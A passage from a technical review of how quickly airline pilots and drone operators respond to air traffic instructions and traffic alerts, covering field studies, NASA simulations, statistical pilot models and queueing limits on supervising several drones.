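Pilots may react to speed instructions as quickly as to altitude instructions, even though the delay for speed changes is longer. In the performance figures that Lutz and colleagues used, an airliner on approach needs 224 to 269 seconds to lose 51 knots. At that rate, the first 2.5 knots take 11 to 13 seconds. A descending aircraft passes the 100-foot threshold in about 4 seconds at the average rate they observed. The difference of 7 to 9 seconds is about the same size as the gap between the two average delays.

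The Los Angeles recordings are mostly of routine instructions, whereas the 1991 messages were all about avoiding traffic. Urgency probably affects response times a good deal. In a simulation by Consiglio and colleagues, pilots took 15.4 seconds to respond to a suggestion from onboard equipment when a conflict had lower priority and 7.7 seconds when it had higher priority. Pilots might also turn sooner after an urgent instruction than they do on a normal approach to Los Angeles, but the approach data do not show how much sooner.

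### What 830,000 clearances add

*Analysis and prediction of pilot response time to air traffic control clearances* (Wüstenbecker, Renkhoff and colleagues, 2025) examined 831,311 clearances from 13 weeks of Swedish air traffic. The mean delay before a manoeuvre began was 20.5 seconds, almost the same as the 20.7 seconds for all manoeuvres together in the much smaller Los Angeles study. The most common delay was only about 11 seconds, but some delays lasted more than a minute.

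| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi and Boole, as used in 1992 | Controller's first word | End of correct readback | mean 10.9 s |
| Lutz and colleagues | End of instruction | Start of readback | mean 0.6 s |
| Lutz and colleagues | End of instruction | First visible change of heading, altitude or speed | means 16.7, 16.7 and 25.5 s |
| Wüstenbecker and colleagues | Controller enters clearance in the computer | Aircraft completes 5% of the change | mean 20.5 s |
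| Krauth and colleagues | Start of instruction | Start of turn away from planned route | 20 and 22 s (two cases) |

The two averages agree closely partly because the researchers excluded very long delays. The Swedish average includes only delays below 90 seconds. When Wüstenbecker and colleagues included delays of up to 15 minutes, the figures rose by several minutes. Lutz and colleagues likewise treated delays above 100 seconds as errors. Some limit is necessary, because a change ten minutes after an instruction may have nothing to do with it. But a 90-second limit also excludes any pilot who really did take two minutes, and such a pilot matters more for safety than thousands who took 15 seconds.

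Timing in the Swedish study also stops at different points for different manoeuvres. For a 20-degree turn, 5 per cent is one degree. For a descent of 10,000 feet, it is 500 feet, which takes more than 11 seconds at the average descent rate in the data, even if the pilot acts at once. This may help explain why changes of altitude appeared to start latest and turns earliest.

In other cases the measured time can end before the pilot has acted on the instruction. Suppose an aircraft is climbing through 28,000 feet towards 30,000 when the controller clears it to 34,000. It will complete 5 per cent of the new change after another 300 feet, or about 8 seconds at the average climb rate. The pilot could still be reading back the message. Altitude changes made up 76 per cent of the clearances, so this could affect the overall average considerably.

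The start of each response is also uncertain, because there were no voice recordings. Wüstenbecker and colleagues assumed that controllers entered each clearance in the computer as they gave it. The pilot's measured response time is therefore too long if the controller typed before speaking and too short if the controller typed afterwards. Position data also arrived only every five seconds. Averaging over so many clearances will largely cancel random errors, but not those caused by a habit of typing early or late.

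The large sample is more useful for comparisons. Pilots started manoeuvres sooner at low altitude, where they are usually taking off or landing, than at cruising height. Delays were 10 to 20 per cent longer between 21:00 and 04:00. Wüstenbecker and colleagues suggest that differences in alertness may explain both patterns. They also note that a larger share of night flights are at cruising height, so altitude may explain part of the night-time increase. The median delays of the fastest and slowest airlines differed by about 5 seconds.

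Wüstenbecker and colleagues then trained a machine-learning model to predict when a manoeuvre would start and finish. It accounted for 73 to 82 per cent of the variation in finishing times, depending on the type of manoeuvre. For starting times, it accounted for 24 per cent with turns, 17 per cent with speed changes and only 1 per cent with altitude changes. They attributed the difference to human factors missing from the data, since the aircraft's performance largely determines how long a manoeuvre takes once it has begun.

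Human variation can explain only part of the poor result for altitude. The model's altitude predictions were wrong by an average of 294 seconds, so the test included delays of many minutes. Some of these delays may have been the pilot's choice rather than a slow reaction, because a controller can let a pilot decide when to begin a descent, and the data did not mark such clearances.

Controllers can allow for a constant delay by speaking earlier, but the variation still matters because they cannot know in advance which pilot will be slow. Aircraft in the Swedish data ended up miles apart after identical instructions to turn 40 degrees right. In a 2004 simulation by Rantanen and colleagues, controllers positioned and separated aircraft less accurately when pilots' response times varied more.

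### Matching radio calls to flight tracks

To measure how quickly pilots respond when another aircraft is in the way, researchers need to know why the controller gave each instruction. Radio recordings can contain that information, but listening to thousands of hours takes too long. Lutz and colleagues used speech-recognition software to transcribe the calls and simple rules to pick out the instructions. A pilot who checked the results against the audio found that the software had correctly identified 83 per cent of the call signs and 85 per cent of the instructions, but only 70 per cent of the speed instructions. Lutz and colleagues therefore checked their 600 transmissions by hand before calculating any delays.

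Krauth and colleagues have tried to automate more of the work. They put a radio receiver on the roof of a university building in Delft and recorded radio traffic from one of the Maastricht centre's sectors between 25 August and 17 September 2025. Their software cuts the recording into stretches of speech and transcribes them with a version of OpenAI's speech-recognition model, Whisper, that had been trained further on air traffic radio. In a test on such recordings, this version got about 15 per cent of the words wrong, compared with 95 per cent for the original.

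A second model finds the call sign in each transcript. The software compares that call sign with those of aircraft in the area at the time and accepts the closest match if it is similar enough. It can match a call even when the transcript contains "navigator six alfa hotel" instead of "channex six alfa hotel".

The last step is to find the manoeuvre. The software compares each aircraft's track with its flight plan, so that it does not mistake a planned turn for a response to the controller. When an aircraft leaves its planned route, the software calculates how close it would have come to other aircraft if it had stayed on that route. If it would have come too close and the deviation increased the distance, the software treats the deviation as resolving a conflict. The response time is the interval between the controller's call and the start of the deviation.

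This should make the start of a turn more certain than a fixed threshold of 2.5 degrees does, but few cases remain after all the steps. The software found a call sign in about 80 per cent of transmissions and matched 44 per cent to an aircraft on a typical day. Fewer than 1 per cent of flights showed a possible conflict resolution, and the researchers still had to check each one by hand. The method may also miss some of the most urgent exchanges, because people in a hurry may shorten a call sign or leave it out.

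Krauth and colleagues described three flights in detail. One turned away from a conflict after 20 seconds, and took 39 seconds to respond to a later instruction to return to its route. The Ryanair flight at the start of this section turned away after 22 seconds. About 90 seconds before the third flight was due to turn, the controller told the pilot to continue straight ahead. That interval reflects how far ahead the controller was planning, not how quickly the pilot reacted. An automatic system that measured the time from each call to the next event would have counted it as a very slow response.

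The 20 and 22 seconds include the time the controller spent speaking, because the time stamps mark the beginning of each stretch of speech. Lutz and colleagues started timing when the controller stopped talking. The method also works only for turns, and only in airspace where aircraft follow planned routes, but in much of Europe airlines can now fly more directly between points of their choice.

The method also cannot measure how quickly a controller reacts to a conflict. Krauth and colleagues explained in their published answers to reviewers, *Reviews and Responses for A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction*, that radio and track data do not show when a controller first notices a conflict. They suggested that eye tracking or physiological measurements might help.

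### The fixed 30 seconds in risk models

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, needs response times to judge how far apart aircraft should be, because when a controller sees two aircraft getting too close, there must still be enough distance between them for an instruction to take effect. Krauth and colleagues write that ICAO's collision risk models have historically used conservative fixed values, such as 30 seconds for a pilot's reaction to a critical instruction. They cite ICAO's *Global Operational Data Link Document (GOLD)* (2013), a guide to exchanging messages with aircraft by data link.

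Thirty seconds is a cautious estimate compared with the averages. It is nearly twice the mean delay for a turn at Los Angeles, and about two standard deviations above it. The margin is much smaller for slow responses. A quarter of the speed changes at Los Angeles took 30 seconds or more to become visible. In the 1991 recordings, a radio exchange at the 95th percentile took 22.5 seconds to the end of the pilot's readback, and the slowest took 40 seconds. If the 30 seconds must cover the time from the controller's first word to a visible turn, some urgent instructions will take longer.

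The right time allowance also depends on how the message reaches the pilot. Perks (2025) reports in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Separation and Airspace Safety* that the timing model ICAO's separation panel uses relies heavily on the method of communication. Perks, who represents the international federation of controllers' associations on the panel, expects that satellite voice links could let aircraft fly closer together where VHF radio is unavailable.

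A risk model that uses a single fixed response time treats every pilot alike. If that time is set at 30 seconds and pilots have 40 seconds to act, every response in the model is in time. A full distribution would include the share of pilots who need more than 40 seconds, and ICAO could then adjust the required distance until the risk of collision was acceptably low. One of the reviewers of the Maastricht study argued that the 95th or 99th percentile would matter more than the average, and Krauth and colleagues agreed. Estimating the 99th percentile directly would take at least hundreds of urgent instructions, and Krauth and colleagues have so far published response times for two turns away from a conflict.

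## What has been measured for pilots of unmanned aircraft

Drone pilots who fly among other aircraft have to follow radio instructions just as pilots on board do. ICAO wrote in 2011 that unmanned aircraft may have to respond in the same way as crewed ones. This is hard to check because the FAA's rules require pilots to respond promptly but set no limit in seconds. In the early 2010s, researchers from NASA and California State University, Long Beach, began timing drone pilots in simulators.

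In some of these experiments a controller told the pilot what to do. In others the pilot saw a traffic alert and had to work out a manoeuvre, which took much longer.

### The four parts of a measured response

"Measured response" was the researchers' term for the time from the end of a controller's instruction until the manoeuvre shows on the controller's display. They divided it into four parts, which *Air Traffic Controller Performance and Acceptability of Multiple UAS* (unmanned aerial systems), by Vu, Strybel and colleagues, defines as follows:

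| Part | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken reply | Controller finishes the instruction | Pilot begins to reply |
| Pilot's input | Controller finishes the instruction | Pilot begins to enter a command |
| Aircraft's response | Pilot finishes entering the command | Aircraft begins to manoeuvre |
| Display | Aircraft begins to manoeuvre | Manoeuvre appears on the controller's display |

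The four parts do not add up to the total time. The spoken reply and the pilot's input overlap because they start at the same moment, and none of the parts includes the time between beginning and finishing a command. In the traffic-alert simulation by Fern and colleagues, that interval made up more than a third of the time from the alert to the final command.

Conrad Rorie and Lisa Fern later closed this gap by also recording when the pilot sends the first and final versions of a command. In their example, a controller orders a left turn to a heading of 120 degrees, and the pilot mistakenly sends 110, then corrects it. Timing only the first command would show a quick response, even though the drone was turning to the wrong heading.

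### Pilots with no other task

Jay Shively of NASA and his colleagues published the first results in 2013. Pilots took an average of 2.5 seconds to begin their spoken reply, and between 1.7 and 7.63 seconds to begin entering a command. The shortest input time is below the average reply time, so some pilots may have begun entering the command before they replied.

The conditions of the experiment reported in *Measuring UAS Pilot Responses to Common Air Traffic Clearances* (Ziccardi, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) favoured quick responses. The 14 pilots were qualified to fly on instruments and had an average of 1,171 flight hours. None had flown a drone, but all knew the simulated control station from an earlier study. Two retired controllers read out 15 instructions, such as an order to descend or to change radio frequency, and each pilot went through the list twice. The controller gave each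 instruction only after an observer had confirmed that the pilot was ready. The pilot's map showed no other traffic, and the pilot's only task was to carry out each instruction as quickly and accurately as possible.

The 2.5-second reply is close to what Kim Cardosi found on tapes of real en route traffic, where pilots took an average of 2.68 seconds to answer an ordinary instruction to turn and 3.31 seconds when the turn was to avoid traffic. The drone pilots were waiting for a call, so one would expect them to answer sooner than busy crews, especially as Cardosi's averages include some very long silences. The standard deviation for ordinary turns was 4.6 seconds, well above the mean, and controllers had to repeat 12 per cent of their messages, sometimes because the pilot had not answered. Pilots approaching Los Angeles in the study by Lutz and colleagues needed only 0.64 seconds. An attentive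 drone pilot may therefore be slower to answer than an attentive airline pilot, although the two sets of figures come from very different work.

### How much delay controllers accept

The two controllers in the first experiment generally rated a spoken reply as unacceptable if it took more than five seconds. But they were managing no other traffic, so a late reply did not delay any other aircraft. Vu, Morales and colleagues repeated the test in *Influence of UAS Pilot Communication and Execution Delay on Controller’s Acceptability Ratings* with eight qualified controllers, six of them recently retired. Each managed a simulated sector with three streams of arrivals for Los Angeles and one drone flying at 110 knots.

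A stand-in pilot working for the researchers flew the drone. Software delayed the stand-in's voice by 1.5 or 5 seconds, and after replying, the stand-in waited for a countdown of 1.5 or 5 seconds before starting to enter the command. The experiment therefore measured how much delay controllers would tolerate and gives little information about how quickly drone pilots respond. Without the countdown, the stand-in needed about five seconds to begin an input, and the stand-in who flew the crewed aircraft needed three to six.

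After each 40-minute scenario, the controllers rated the delays on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the drone pilot's spoken delay acceptable in 92 per cent of cases when the added delay was short and in 64 per cent when it was long. Each percentage is based on only 14 ratings, of which about 13 were acceptable for the short delays and about 9 for the long ones. The researchers excluded one controller who had not followed the instructions, and each of the other seven rated two scenarios with short spoken delays and two with long ones. The average rating never fell below the midpoint of the scale, and the differences between the averages were not statistically significant.

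When the drone's replies were late, the controllers also became less satisfied with replies from crewed aircraft, finding them acceptable in 71 per cent of cases, down from 92, even though the software did not delay them. Those replies did become slightly slower, from 0.78 to 1.06 seconds, perhaps because the drone's late replies collided with other calls on the frequency. But the controllers probably also judged each scenario as a whole, since their ratings of the spoken replies and of the pilots' inputs had a correlation of 0.74.

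Delays in the pilot's input mattered less to the controllers, although the drone's pilot began it 6 to 11 seconds after the instruction. One likely reason is that a controller hears a late reply immediately but can see a late turn only on the radar display. At 110 knots, a drone covers only 0.15 nautical miles in five seconds. Controllers might be less patient with a faster aircraft.

The later experiment by Vu and colleagues put one, two or four drones in the sector, flying at 120 or 240 knots. The only delay it kept was the 1.5-second voice delay. Eight controllers gave the drone pilots average ratings between 4.75 and 5.5, not significantly lower than those for the crewed aircraft. But aircraft came too close together an average of 2.6 times per scenario, and this tended to happen more often with more drones. About half of these cases involved a drone. Controllers can evidently find a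 delay acceptable while the traffic as a whole becomes less safe.

### From a traffic alert to a command

A controller's instruction gives the pilot the heading or altitude to enter, but after a traffic alert the pilot has to work out what to enter. In the detect-and-avoid simulation by Fern and colleagues, pilots began to enter a command an average of 19 seconds after the alert, more than twice the longest input time of 7.63 seconds in the first measured-response experiment. The pilots in the simulation also had other tasks, and no observer had checked that they were ready.

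Pilots may have deliberately waited for some of those 19 seconds. The alert could appear as early as 110 seconds before the closest approach, so they often had time to see how the situation developed.

Fern and colleagues concluded that pilots do much of their deciding while they are entering a command. The advanced displays, which had planning tools, did not significantly change when pilots started the entry, but they shortened the time from the start of the entry to the final command by about 9 seconds.

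Pilots started after 16.8 seconds when traffic was shown on a separate screen and after 21.9 seconds when it was shown on the main map, although the researchers had predicted that the main map would be faster. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance and had disappeared by the time the pilots sent their final command. Fern and colleagues suggest that pilots with a separate screen may have started earlier because they knew they would have to transfer information between screens.

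Pilots called the controller an average of 29 seconds after the alert, 10 seconds after they had begun to enter a command. They informed the controller of 97 per cent of their manoeuvres, but they did so before the drone received the command in only 65 per cent of cases. In the other cases, they may have felt they had no time to ask.

Mueller, Isaacson and Stevens (2016), in *Air Traffic Controller Acceptability of Unmanned Aircraft System Detect-and-Avoid Thresholds*, had 15 retired controllers manage busy simulated traffic near San Francisco while drone pilots asked to avoid other aircraft at different times. The controllers thought a request 120 seconds before the closest approach was too early, because they might still resolve the conflict themselves. The researchers recommend that pilots wait until about 80 seconds before the closest approach, or a distance of 6 nautical miles, before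 asking to manoeuvre. If the other aircraft is already within 60 seconds and 4 nautical miles, the pilot should manoeuvre at once.

The average pilot in the simulation by Fern and colleagues would fit this schedule almost exactly. If the alert comes 110 seconds before the closest approach and the pilot calls 29 seconds later, 81 seconds remain. The pilot then gives the final command with 76 seconds left when using the advanced displays, or 68 when using the basic ones. But slower pilots, or those who get a late alert because the other aircraft has suddenly turned, will often have no time to ask.

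### What the display changes

Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016), in *Piloted “Well Clear” Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, used a later NASA simulation to measure how fast pilots responded and whether they stayed far enough away from other aircraft. They tested 16 active-duty military pilots, who had flown drones for an average of 1,100 hours. Each pilot flew four missions, each with a different display and six to eight encounters.

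The distance that a drone has to keep from other aircraft is known as "well clear". Because a fast approach leaves less time to act, the definition depends on time as well as distance. It uses a quantity called modified tau:

τ = (r² − D²) / (r × v)

Here r is the distance between the aircraft, v is their closing speed, and D is 4,000 feet. τ is roughly the time until they are 4,000 feet apart. A drone is no longer well clear if τ is below 35 seconds, the aircraft are less than 450 feet apart in height, and they are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. Two aircraft closing at 300 knots reach the 35-second limit when they are about 3.1 nautical miles apart.

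A spoken alert, "Traffic, Separate", sounded up to 75 seconds before the drone would stop being well clear, and pilots were supposed to contact the controller before manoeuvring. At 25 seconds, it changed to "Traffic, Maneuver Now", and pilots were supposed to manoeuvre without asking.

The table shows how often a predicted loss of well clear actually happened, counting only cases that the researchers considered the pilot's responsibility.

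| Display | Help in choosing a manoeuvre | Losses of well clear |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | None | just under 20% |
| Vector planner | An arrow that the pilot turns to test a heading, and coloured blocks for altitude | about 10% |
| Stratway+ | Yellow bands that mark headings and altitudes to avoid | 6% |
| Omni Bands | Bands whose colour and pattern show how urgent the threat would be | 4% |

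Both displays with bands were significantly better than the information-only display, but their advantage over the vector planner was less certain. Pilots with the vector planner took up to three to five seconds longer on average than those with bands, probably because they had to turn the arrow to find a safe heading, while the bands showed all the headings at once.

The few losses of well clear with Omni Bands all happened when the aircraft were already moving apart and the software wrongly gave no alert. So pilots with this display stayed well clear in every encounter where the alert worked and the other aircraft did not turn too late.

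Slow responses caused few of the losses of well clear. More often, the pilot chose a manoeuvre that did not create enough distance, or turned back to the planned route too soon. Extra time doesn't prevent such mistakes if the display gives no help. Even with 70 to 80 seconds' warning, pilots whose display gave only information lost well clear in 9 of 36 encounters, compared with 8 of 96 for the other three displays combined.

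Very short warning times did matter. When the first reliable alert came less than 10 seconds before the predicted loss, 36 of 60 encounters ended in a loss, compared with 4 of 15 when it came 10 to 20 seconds before. Beyond 20 seconds, additional time made little difference. Most of the losses at short notice happened because the other aircraft had changed course late, and the researchers did not blame the pilots.

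Pilots avoided a loss in 24 of the 60 most urgent encounters, which is surprising because 10 seconds is about half the average time to a first input in the simulation by Fern and colleagues. Mueller and colleagues explain that pilots had often noticed the other aircraft before the alert and were ready to act. With the bands, they could watch a red area grow towards their heading.

### A statistical model of the pilot

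RTCA, a US organisation that writes technical standards for aviation equipment, needed to know how much detect-and-avoid systems reduce risk. One measure is the risk ratio, the number of separation violations with the system divided by the number without it. A reliable estimate takes tens of thousands of encounters, far more than pilots can fly in a simulator, so researchers run the encounters on a computer and replace the pilot with a mathematical model fitted to pilots' measured responses.

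The model by Mueller and colleagues describes the time from the first alert until the pilot sends an avoiding manoeuvre. They combined the results for the two displays with bands and split them according to whether the first alert came more or less than 25 seconds before the predicted loss of well clear. In both groups, a gamma distribution fitted best. Its density is

f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k)

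where t is the response time, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it, and Γ is the gamma function, which makes the total probability equal to 1. The mean is kθ and the standard deviation is θ√k. The curve starts at zero, rises to a peak and has a long tail on the slow side, so it allows for occasional very slow pilots and rules out negative times.

The tail matters in practice. Suppose, for illustration, that response times have a mean of 20 seconds and a standard deviation of 10 (round numbers, not the fitted values), which gives k = 4 and θ = 5. Under the gamma distribution, 2.1 per cent of responses would be above 45 seconds. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives only 0.6 per cent, so a designer who used it would expect less than a third as many of these very slow responses.

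Pilots responded significantly faster when the first alert was the urgent one. They had also been told not to ask the controller in such cases, and skipping the radio call saves time, so this does not prove that urgency made them think faster.

The model probably describes better performance than a designer could expect in service, because it covers only the two best displays and leaves out any corrections after the first command. The controllers also had instructions not to refuse any request. The pilots had six to eight encounters per mission and knew that aircraft would keep coming. Mueller and colleagues cite an RTCA estimate that a drone in real operations meets an aircraft without a transponder less than once in five flight hours. A pilot who has seen no threat for hours may well take longer to react to one.

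At the same time, Kuffner, Guendel and Darrah were developing a more detailed pilot model based on the same alerts and the Omni Bands display. Mueller and colleagues recommend such models for more realistic simulations and their own distributions for simpler ones.

### Finding the right drone on a map

NASA has also tested pilots who control several aircraft at once and must therefore keep track of where each one is. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, measured how long it takes to find one of several drones on a map. Five professional military helicopter pilots sat in a simulated cockpit and gave tasks to a growing number of drones, up to seven. From time to time, a text message on the right-hand screen told them to look at a particular drone. Cameras tracked their eyes, and the researchers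 measured the time from when the eyes left the message to when they settled on the correct drone.

The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four, 0.75 with six and 0.67 with seven. Shillig and colleagues conclude that pilots became less aware of the drones' positions once there were more than two. The evidence for this is weak, because none of the differences was statistically significant and the median with four drones was almost as low as with two. The times varied more with six or seven drones than with three or four, but they varied nearly as much with two, which the researchers attribute to too little training at the start.

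When pilots were unsure, their eyes sometimes went first to the wrong drone, often one they had recently dealt with, and then jumped to the right one. In one case, a pilot looked at three other places on the map before finding the drone, and the whole search took half a second.

Searching the map is therefore a small part of a response that lasts tens of seconds. But the pilots had just read the drone's name and been told to look for it. A supervisor who has to discover which drone is in trouble could take much longer, and a supervisor who mistakes one drone for another could send a command to the wrong one.

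### Avoiding a collision within seconds

Volunteers had much less time in an experiment by Kuru, Worthington and colleagues (2026), reported in *AITL-WING-HITL*. The 23 volunteers, all male staff or students at a British university, used a force-sensitive hand controller to steer simulated drones away from other aircraft. Each drone had two safety zones around it. Once another aircraft entered the outer zone, the volunteer had 3 seconds before it reached the inner zone and up to 6 seconds before a collision.

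After 13 minutes of instruction and practice, each volunteer completed six seven-minute episodes. In the first two, only the volunteer could prevent a collision. In the other four, the drone automatically avoided the other aircraft if that aircraft entered the inner zone, which counted as a failure. A volunteer who failed had to repeat the episode.

Only four volunteers had to repeat an episode. Three repeated the third and one repeated the fifth. Nobody had a collision in the first two episodes. The volunteers also learned to make smaller detours. In the first scenario, their average deviation from the planned route fell from 938 metres to 837 on the second attempt, compared with 730 for the automatic system. Height was hard to judge on the flat map, and in the two scenarios where the volunteers had to fly above or below other aircraft, they improved by only about 30 metres, which was not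 statistically significant.

The volunteers could see the other aircraft approaching and received warnings before the critical moment, so they could plan a turn in advance and then choose when to make it. They were also asked to keep their detours short by manoeuvring as close to the inner zone as they safely could. The 3 seconds are the time available at the end of this process, so the results do not mean that people can notice a conflict and resolve it in 3 seconds. The main results are distances flown, not response times.

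The volunteers were also concentrating on one task for less than an hour and knew that conflicts would occur. Even so, three other people withdrew partway through, and the experimenter stopped a fourth because of rising tension. The results exclude these four, who would probably have lowered the success rate. An employer could not assume that every operator would cope.

### The measured times compared

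The last two rows of the table show the time available to the volunteers in the study by Kuru and colleagues, and the other rows show response times. The times in the experiment with stand-in pilots include the delays that the researchers added.

| Study | Participants and task | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shively and colleagues, with the method described by Ziccardi and colleagues | 14 pilots new to drones, carrying out single instructions with no other task | End of instruction | Start of spoken reply | mean 2.5 s |
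| Same experiment | Same | End of instruction | Start of input | 1.7 to 7.63 s |
| Vu and colleagues, one drone in the sector | Stand-in pilot with added delays, rated by 7 controllers | End of instruction | Start of spoken reply | means about 2.1 s (short delay) and 5.5 s (long delay) |
| Same experiment | Same | End of instruction | Start of input | means 6.3 to 10.6 s |
| Fern and colleagues | 12 military drone pilots, avoiding traffic while handling messages and checklists | Alert | Start of input | mean 19 s |
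| Same experiment | Same | Alert | Start of call to controller | mean 29 s |
| Same experiment | Same | Alert | Final command sent | means 34 s (advanced display) and 42 s (basic display) |
| Mueller and colleagues, four displays | 16 military drone pilots, avoiding traffic during simulated missions | First alert | Avoiding manoeuvre sent | gamma distribution, with shorter times after urgent alerts |
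| Shillig and colleagues | 5 military helicopter pilots, finding a named drone among 2 to 7 | Eyes leave the message | Eyes settle on the drone | medians 0.48 to 0.80 s |
| Kuru and colleagues | 23 volunteers, steering drones away from expected conflicts | Outer zone entered | Inner zone entered | 3 s available |
| Same experiment | Same | Outer zone entered | Collision | up to 6 s available |

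## Waiting for attention when one operator supervises several vehicles

Most of the drone pilots timed in simulators had only one aircraft, so they could turn to it as soon as it needed attention. An operator with several vehicles may be busy with one when another gets into trouble. The second vehicle has to wait, which lengthens the response time even if the operator deals with each problem as quickly as before.

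### Neglect time, interaction time and capacity

Neglect time (NT) is how long an operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. It may end suddenly, as when an engine fails, or gradually, as when a navigation system drifts. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to put things right, including working out what is wrong, choosing a remedy and sending the command. Researchers who worked with ground robots combined the two in a formula for the number of vehicles one person can handle:

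capacity = NT / IT + 1

Suppose each drone can fly for 60 seconds without help and then needs 15 seconds of attention. One operator's capacity is then 60/15 + 1 = 5 drones. While the first drone flies on its own, the operator can help the four others for 15 seconds each and return to the first just as it needs help again. Researchers call this capacity the fan-out, and *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on controlling drone fleets, still cites it as the way to estimate how many drones a person can control.

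The formula is valid only if the vehicles take turns perfectly and the operator notices every problem at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the wait time (WT), which is how long a vehicle that needs help goes without it:

capacity = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With an average wait of 10 seconds, the capacity in the example falls from 5 to 60/25 + 1 = 3.4, so the operator can supervise three drones.

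Wait time arises either because the operator is busy with another vehicle, so that problems form a queue, or because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. A faster operator or a simpler control panel shortens the queue but does not help much with an unnoticed problem, which can last for minutes even when the operator has nothing else to do.

Cummings and Mitchell add the wait to the interaction time, even though waiting does not use up the operator's time. With the wait, each drone spends 25 of every 85 seconds below the acceptable level. Counting only the interaction time would ignore this and make the wait appear to help, because each drone would need 15 seconds of attention every 85 seconds instead of every 75, and the operator could serve 5.7 of them. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result of their calculation, which includes the wait, as an upper limit on how many vehicles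 a person can control, not as a prediction.

### How a queue builds up

If two of the drones in the example need help at the same moment, the operator spends 15 seconds on the first while the second waits. Helping the second takes another 15 seconds, so it is back to normal after 30. A third drone that needed help at the same moment as the others would be back to normal after 45 seconds.

Such coincidences become more common with each added vehicle. In the table below, the averages are still 60 and 15 seconds, but both times vary at random, as in the standard queueing model of one mechanic who looks after several machines. The operator in this model notices every problem immediately and never slows down.

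| Drones | Average wait for attention | Average time until the problem is solved | Share of time the operator is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 15 s | 20% |
| 2 | 3 s | 18 s | 38% |
| 3 | 7 s | 22 s | 55% |
| 4 | 12 s | 27 s | 69% |
| 5 | 19 s | 34 s | 80% |

When an operator supervises five drones instead of one, the time until a problem is solved more than doubles. With five drones, the operator attends to about three in ten problems immediately, and the others wait 27 seconds on average.

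The wait depends on the number of drones, so a designer cannot calculate the capacity from a single wait time. With three drones, the 7-second wait gives a capacity of 3.7, so three is within the limit. With four, the 12-second wait gives 3.2, so four is too many. Four drones also keep the operator busy almost 70 per cent of the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse above that level.

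Real operators also lose time when they switch vehicles, because they have to remember what the next one was doing and work out what has changed. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this delay separately, because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone but not when the operator had understood its situation.

### Problems the operator has not noticed

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in the experiment with four simulated armed drones that Mitchell and colleagues first reported in 2005. Twelve people, mostly officer cadets and serving officers, each completed two 30-minute sessions. One session had seven events that forced them to change the plan, and the other had 13.

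Vehicles waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed they needed help. These appear to be totals for a session, not single waits. Typical cases were a drone left circling because the operator had forgotten to fire at its target, and a drone that flew into a dangerous area while nobody tried to redirect it. Unnoticed problems made up 63 per cent of all delay in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one, where the total also included the time operators spent working on each problem.

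Adding the waits to the formula lowered the predicted capacity in the busier session by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. The reduction was 36 per cent even with management by exception, which gave operators 30 seconds to stop a drone from arming or firing. That arrangement removed many routine tasks, but operators still had to notice when a plan had gone wrong.

The least successful display was meant to prevent overload by highlighting periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggesting ways to spread out the work. Operators became so absorbed in improving the future schedule that they neglected the drones' immediate needs, and the queues also grew.

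Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are uncertain. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the measured times are a poor guide to those in an actual mission. The researchers classed a wait as unnoticed when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing. A wait would have been classed this way even if the operator had seen the problem and was thinking about it, so the 264 seconds may include some deliberation.

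A later NASA simulation gives more direct evidence that people overlook problems. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues asked ten certified drone pilots to supervise four small drones mapping a wildfire. In one scenario, a drone's battery began to drain much too fast, and in another, the weather worsened around all four drones. Each pilot faced both problems with and without a software assistant that reported rising risk and recommended a response.

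| | Battery fault, no assistant | Battery fault, assistant | Bad weather, no assistant | Bad weather, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots who acted | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mean time from event to first action | 78 s | 43 s | 67 s | 34 s |

Most pilots without the assistant never noticed the battery fault, so the 78 seconds describe only the two who did. The 43 seconds come from only five of the ten pilots who acted on the fault with the assistant. Dulchinos and colleagues found no significant differences in performance overall, but eight pilots acted on the fault only when they had the assistant. If the assistant made no difference, the chance of all eight differing in the same direction would be less than 1 in 100.

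The pilots rated their workload as low in every condition, so too much work was not the reason they missed the fault. An alarm might therefore have helped more than giving them fewer drones.

### One, three and five aircraft

Monk, Rorie and colleagues, in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tested the effect of the number of aircraft more directly at NASA's Ames Research Center. Military drone pilots flew simulated Reapers for 40 minutes at a time, once with one aircraft, once with three and once with five. (The abstract mentions 16 pilots, but the method section lists 15, which also fits the statistics.) The pilots sent each aircraft to circle over places of interest for four or five minutes, and had to avoid other traffic on the way.

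The main map showed traffic alerts for only one of the pilot's aircraft at a time. If another aircraft had a conflict, the pilot heard the alert and saw it on a small panel, then had to click to switch the map to that aircraft. On average, pilots sent their first command to avoid a conflict 12.1 seconds after the alert with one aircraft, 15.0 seconds with three and 15.2 seconds with five. Nearly all of the increase came from cases where two aircraft had a conflict at the same time.

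| | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alert, for the aircraft on the map | 12.7 s | 12.2 s | 12.4 s |
| One alert, for another aircraft | – | 14.3 s | 15.5 s |
| Two alerts, aircraft on the map | – | 17.2 s | 17.0 s |
| Two alerts, other aircraft | – | 30.5 s | 28.1 s |
| Time before sending an aircraft back to its route | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Extra time circling after a task was finished | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
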